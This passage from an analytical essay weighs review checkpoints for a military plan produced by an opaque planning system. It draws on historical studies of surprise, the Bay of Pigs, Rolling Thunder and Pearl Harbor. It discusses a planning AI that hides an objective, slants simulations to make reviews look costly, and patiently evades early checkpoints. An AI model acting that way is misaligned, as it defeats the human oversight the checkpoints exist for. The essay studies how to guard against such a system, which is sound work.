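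Schwartz (1990), in *A Theory and Model for the Planning of Land Combat*, got less favourable results from 260 battles fought between 1937 and 1982. Surprise alone did not significantly predict whether an attack succeeded, though the ratio of attacking to defending tanks did. Against each of three types of defence, attacks with surprise succeeded only four to six percentage points more often than attacks without it. But only 34 of the attacks in that comparison had surprise, so chance could easily have hidden a much larger effect or produced a difference this small. A modified version of Dupuy's model did not significantly predict the outcomes either.

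Schwartz still kept surprise as a factor because it contributed to models that included other variables. In the thesis's worked example, an attacker with a 3:2 advantage in tanks over a defender in a prepared position has about a 50% chance of success without surprise and 77% with it. But even if surprise made no difference, an effect at least as strong as the one behind that estimate would appear by chance about one time in eight.

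Other writers report much bigger effects of surprise. Jim Storr's *The Human Face of War*, quoted on the blog Defense and Freedom (2014), puts the success rate of armoured attacks at typically 40% to 54% without surprise and about 75% with it. Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) collected 169 cases, mostly from the two world wars. In his tactical cases, attackers won clearly in 22 of 39 attacks with surprise, deception or both, and in 13 of 54 with neither. Deception seems to have mattered mainly as a way of achieving surprise, because attackers who surprised the enemy without deception won about as often as those who used it.

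*Ignorant Amateurs*, an Australian Army journal article, repeats a count by Major Charles Franklin that shows an even larger contrast. Of 59 battles without initial surprise, 60% ended in failure, while only 2% of 50 battles with intense surprise ended in defeat. The battles come from the same period as Whaley's and probably from the same collection, so this is not independent support. The comparison also leaves out battles with mild surprise, which would probably have narrowed the gap.

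### Historians usually know who won

Historians generally know the result of an attack when they decide whether it surprised the defenders. An attack looks like a surprise if the defenders collapsed, but the same attack may look like an ordinary failed attack if they recovered within an hour and held.

This can make surprise appear to have a large effect when it has none. Suppose surprise makes no difference and half of 100 attacks succeed. A historian records surprise in 20 of the 50 successes but only 10 of the 50 failures. In the historian's data, 67% of attacks with surprise succeed and 43% of the others do, a gap nearly as wide as Storr's.

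The choice of battles also matters, because Whaley picked his tactical cases from a much larger number, and a collection made to study surprise tends to include famous surprises. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations, whereas earlier estimates exceeded 80%. Skeffington measured how often commanders used deception, not how much it helped. But if the older collections overstate how common deception was, their comparisons of outcomes also deserve some suspicion.

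Selection can also hide a real effect. Schwartz suggests that terrain failed to predict success because attackers who disliked the ground could choose not to attack. Similarly, commanders without surprise may attack only when they have plenty of tanks, while those with fewer attack because they expect to catch the enemy unprepared. Surprise would then look less useful than it was. I don't expect these biases to cancel out, and nobody has shown which is larger. On these data, surprise probably helps, but the benefit could be modest or very large.

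### What a day's pause would lose

Dupuy's multipliers give a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose the coalition achieves complete surprise with the first step the enemy can see, then pauses for a day to review it. The 1.24 that surprise adds to combat power shrinks by a third, so combat power falls from 2.24 to about 1.83, a loss of 18%. That exceeds the maximum acceptable loss of 14% if the checkpoints catch half of hidden objectives, but is well within the 33% limit if they catch 90%.

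The earlier formula can also show how good the checkpoints must be to justify a given loss. With a 10% credence in a hidden objective, a 10% false-alarm rate and no abort cost, staging is better than executing at once if

$$d > \frac{9 + 81c}{40}$$

where d is again the share of hidden objectives that the checkpoints catch in time.

| Pause after the first visible step | Loss after complete surprise | d must exceed | Loss after minor surprise | d must exceed |
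|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23% | 0% | 23% |
| One day | 18% | 60% | 3% | 29% |
| Two days | 37% | 97% | 6% | 35% |
| Three days | 55% | impossible | 9% | 41% |

Review can therefore take perhaps one day if a plan begins with complete surprise, and only if the checkpoints are good. It can take all three days if the plan begins with minor surprise, even with fairly poor checkpoints.

The other studies differ widely on how much losing surprise altogether would reduce the chance of success, and the choice of study matters more here than the length of the pause. In Storr's figures, the chance falls by 28% to 47% of its original value, so the checkpoints would have to catch at least 79% of hidden objectives. In Whaley's cases it falls by 57%, and no checkpoint could make up for that. In Schwartz's it falls by 5% to 10%, and checkpoints that catch 43% of hidden objectives would be enough.

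Combat power is also only a rough measure of a plan's value. A coalition with twice the force it needs could lose 18% of its combat power and still open the strait on time, while the same loss might make the whole operation fail for a coalition with barely enough. The multipliers also describe land battles, whereas stage 5 is an air strike on mobile batteries. Surprise there depends mostly on finding the batteries where the drones mapped them, and a few hours' warning could give them time to move. Dupuy's rate of decline also doesn't describe a warning that arrives before any fighting, which may prevent surprise instead of letting it fade.

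### Surprise the coalition has already lost

A review can only lose surprise that the coalition still has. Kneis's *The Surprise Hypothesis* lists several of Clausewitz's maxims on surprise, including that it is harder to achieve the more time is available and easier in small actions than in large ones. Clausewitz valued surprise but did not think it worth a great deal of time and effort, because in his day it was very hard to mobilise hundreds of thousands of men without anyone noticing.

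Similarly, in the strait case, once tankers and strike aircraft have landed at the two bases, the enemy knows that an attack is likely, whether or not the coalition takes a day to review stage 2. But the enemy doesn't know the hour of the strike, the targets, or that someone has access to its radar network.

*Ignorant Amateurs* distinguishes between two kinds of surprise. *Moral surprise* catches an enemy completely unaware. *Material surprise* catches one who expects an attack but can't respond effectively, like a boxer who knows a punch is coming but not that it will land on his kidney. The paper argues that a force can usually achieve moral surprise only once in an action, but can create material surprise again after the first effect wears off. The coalition might therefore recover some of the surprise lost to a review by changing the hour or direction of the strike. But if the plan is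 opaque, the staff may not know whether it depends on the original hour.

Pauses can even help hide an attack. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it crossed in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final preparations for another exercise. A coalition that moved its aircraft forward, reviewed the result and sent them home would lose time, but its next deployment might cause less alarm.

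### The Bay of Pigs

A review may also disrupt the timing that a plan's parts depend on. This loss of coherence is hardest to see when a commander stops one part and lets the others continue.

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to bring down Fidel Castro. Exile pilots were to destroy his small air force first. Eight bombers attacked Cuban airfields on 15 April but left several aircraft able to fly. The CIA planned another strike for dawn on 17 April, as the exiles came ashore. But the cover story that the first attackers were defecting Cuban pilots was losing credibility, and on the evening of 16 April President Kennedy cancelled the second strike. Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered to let two senior CIA officials argue with Kennedy by telephone. They declined, and the landing went ahead without the second strike.

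Castro's remaining aircraft sank or disabled two supply ships on the first day, one of which carried much of the exiles' ammunition. The exile force surrendered or scattered within three days. More than 100 exiles died and nearly 1,200 became prisoners.

Participants have argued ever since about whether the second strike would have mattered. An inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor found that the immediate cause of defeat was a shortage of ammunition, which resulted from the failure to control the air. The CIA officers who had run the operation blamed the cancelled strike. But the agency's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, blamed poor planning and organisation, and said the invasion might have been doomed from the start. Castro had an army and some 200,000 militia. He had also dispersed his aircraft after the first attack, so another strike might have missed some of them.

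I can't tell from the outcome whether the strike was essential or the landing was doomed anyway. In either case, Kennedy was wrong to cancel the strike without also calling off the landing. Cancelling only the strike reduced the political embarrassment slightly and left the men on the beach with less protection.

Two other choices made matters worse. The first air strike came two days before the landing, and Castro used the warning to arrest tens of thousands of suspected opponents. An earlier version of the plan had put the landing near Trinidad, a town beside mountains where the exiles could have continued as guerrillas. Kennedy wanted a quieter landing, so the CIA moved it to a bay surrounded by swamp, about 130 kilometres from those mountains. The exiles lost their fallback, though Kennedy seems to have believed they still had it.

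### Pausing a plan whose parts depend on one another

The strait coalition could easily repeat the mistake. If a lawyer objects to the relay station or a reviewer distrusts the frigate move, the commander might remove that element and approve the rest. The staff couldn't say what else would have to change, as it could with an ordinary plan. The safest rule is to halt everything that might depend on the suspect part, which for an opaque plan may mean the whole operation. That makes each halt more disruptive, but it avoids sending minesweepers into the lane without the protection the plan assumed.

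A pause can damage coherence even if it leads to no change in the plan. Crews tire, tides and moonlight change, fuel runs down, and the enemy may replace a compromised radar terminal. Suppose the plan has ten elements, each with a 99% chance of staying ready through a day's pause, and fails if any one is missing. The chance that everything is ready is then 90% after one pause and 67% after four, so four reviews alone would reduce the plan's value by 33%. If only four elements were essential, four pauses would reduce it by 15%. The staff can't tell which figure is closer, because it doesn't know which elements are essential.

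The coalition could have the system prepare a version of the plan with a day's review at each checkpoint, then compare it with the original in simulation. Planned pauses should do less harm than improvised ones, since the schedule can allow for tides and tired crews. If the simulator is accurate, the comparison would give a rough estimate of c. But a system with a hidden objective would benefit from making reviews look very harmful, so the staff should run the comparison itself and ask its own fuel, weather and cyber officers how long each preparation would remain usable.

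### Threats that can be called off

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that giving up a choice can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to believe that it will fight. Grant's decision to leave his supply lines at Vicksburg was somewhat similar, though he mainly wanted to move faster.

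Suppose the enemy values keeping the strait closed at 60 units and would lose 100 in the strike. If the enemy is sure the strike will come, it does better to reopen the strait. If it thinks the coalition has an even chance of aborting, it expects to lose only 50, so it holds out. The abort points would then cause a war that the threat might have prevented. They also give the enemy another reason to set off false alarms.

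How much this matters depends on how the plan is meant to work. Schelling distinguished between taking something by force and persuading an opponent to give it up. A strike that destroys the batteries opens the strait whether or not the enemy believed it was coming, but a plan that relies on the enemy government backing down after stage 2 depends almost entirely on that government believing the threat. The strait plan appears to rely on force, but the staff can't rule out that the relay station or the frigates were included as a signal to the enemy.

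Schelling also pointed out that a threat needs a promise not to punish an opponent who complies, since otherwise the opponent has no reason to comply. Abort points can therefore strengthen a threat when they depend on what the enemy does. If the coalition announces that the aircraft will go home once the mines are cleared, the enemy has a reason to clear them. But an enemy that learns the coalition might stop because it distrusts its own planning system has a reason to wait. The coalition could announce the mine-clearing condition and keep its other tripwires secret, although such secrets are hard to keep among several governments.

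### Rolling Thunder

The standard example of pressure applied too slowly is Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to the end of October 1968. President Johnson's government wanted to persuade the North to stop supporting the war in the South without drawing in China or the Soviet Union. The bombing began in the southern part of North Vietnam and moved gradually north. It stopped several times to invite negotiations, once for 37 days, but the North did not give in.

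On one reading, gradualism was to blame. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, later argued this in his book *Strategy for Defeat*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had favoured hitting 94 targets quickly. The slower campaign gave the North time to disperse its fuel, repair its railways and build one of the strongest air defences in the world. American reconnaissance spotted the first sites for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in the spring of 1965, but Washington did not allow attacks on them. In July one of those missiles shot down an American aircraft.

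The other reading is that bombing could not have worked however fast it escalated. Mark Clodfelter (*The Limits of Air Power*, 1989) and Robert Pape (*Bombing to Win*, 1996) argue that the North had little industry to lose, and that the guerrilla war in the South needed so few outside supplies that bombing could not cut them off. Supporters of the first reading point to 1972, when heavier bombing preceded a peace agreement. Clodfelter and Pape reply that by then the North was fighting with tanks and large units, which needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition, and that the United States was demanding less than before.

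I find Clodfelter and Pape more persuasive about the result. Even if the campaign was bound to fail, though, the missile sites show that delay made it more dangerous for the pilots by giving the enemy time to prepare. Rolling Thunder is an imperfect model for staging, since its pauses were offers to negotiate and nobody used them to test whether the plan was sound. The bombing continued for more than three and a half years, and if Clodfelter and Pape are right, a serious review in that time might have been worth far more than the surprise it lost.

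### Putting the abort points before the first visible act

The best reply to all three objections is to review the plan before the enemy can see any sign of it. Japan did this in 1941. Six aircraft carriers left the Kuril Islands for Pearl Harbor on 26 November, while diplomats were still talking in Washington, under orders that allowed their recall if the talks succeeded. According to Gordon Prange's history *At Dawn We Slept*, some officers protested that turning back would be impractical and bad for morale. Admiral Yamamoto told them that anyone unwilling to obey a recall should resign.

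The fleet took a northern route away from merchant shipping and kept radio silence, but could still receive orders. The order to go ahead came on 2 December. According to post-war Japanese accounts, the fleet also had instructions to turn back if the Americans discovered it more than a day or so before the attack. This was in effect a tripwire for lost surprise. The attack on 7 December caught the Americans almost completely unprepared.

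For about a week, Japan had an abort point that did not reduce surprise. A recall would have used up fuel and time, but if nobody had seen the ships, it would have reversed the deployment in the physical, informational and political senses used earlier. The case proves only that such an abort point is possible. People remember Pearl Harbor because the secrecy held, and a fleet crossing an ocean today would have to hide from satellites.

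Staged execution suits plans whose preparations are hidden or do not reveal the plan. Submarines can take up positions, cyber units can gain access, and long-range bombers can leave their home bases and turn back, as American bombers did in 1958. It does not suit plans that need bases in other countries, a lane through a minefield, or mass mobilisation like that of the German army in 1914, which could not have hidden its trains.

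The strait plan is somewhere in between. The coalition could gain access to the radar network before it moved any aircraft, so that two stages would come before the first clearly alarming one. It could also bring the aircraft forward under cover of an exercise. The staff would need to check in simulation that the plan still works in the new order. Nothing can disguise minesweepers clearing a lane under the batteries, so stage 4 and the strike would have to run without a review between them.

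Early checkpoints lose little value, but they have to catch more than about 23% of hidden objectives to make up for their false alarms. A patient planner will leave little for them to find. The enemy also can't react to preparations it hasn't seen, so the staff can't compare the system's most important forecasts, those about enemy reactions, with events.

Suppose the early reviews catch a quarter of hidden objectives. A plan that passes them still has about an 8.5% chance of containing one. If aborting loses nothing, staging is worth 51 units, compared with 50 for executing at once. The commander would be approving the minesweeping and the strike together, with no further review until the batteries and the relay station were destroyed.
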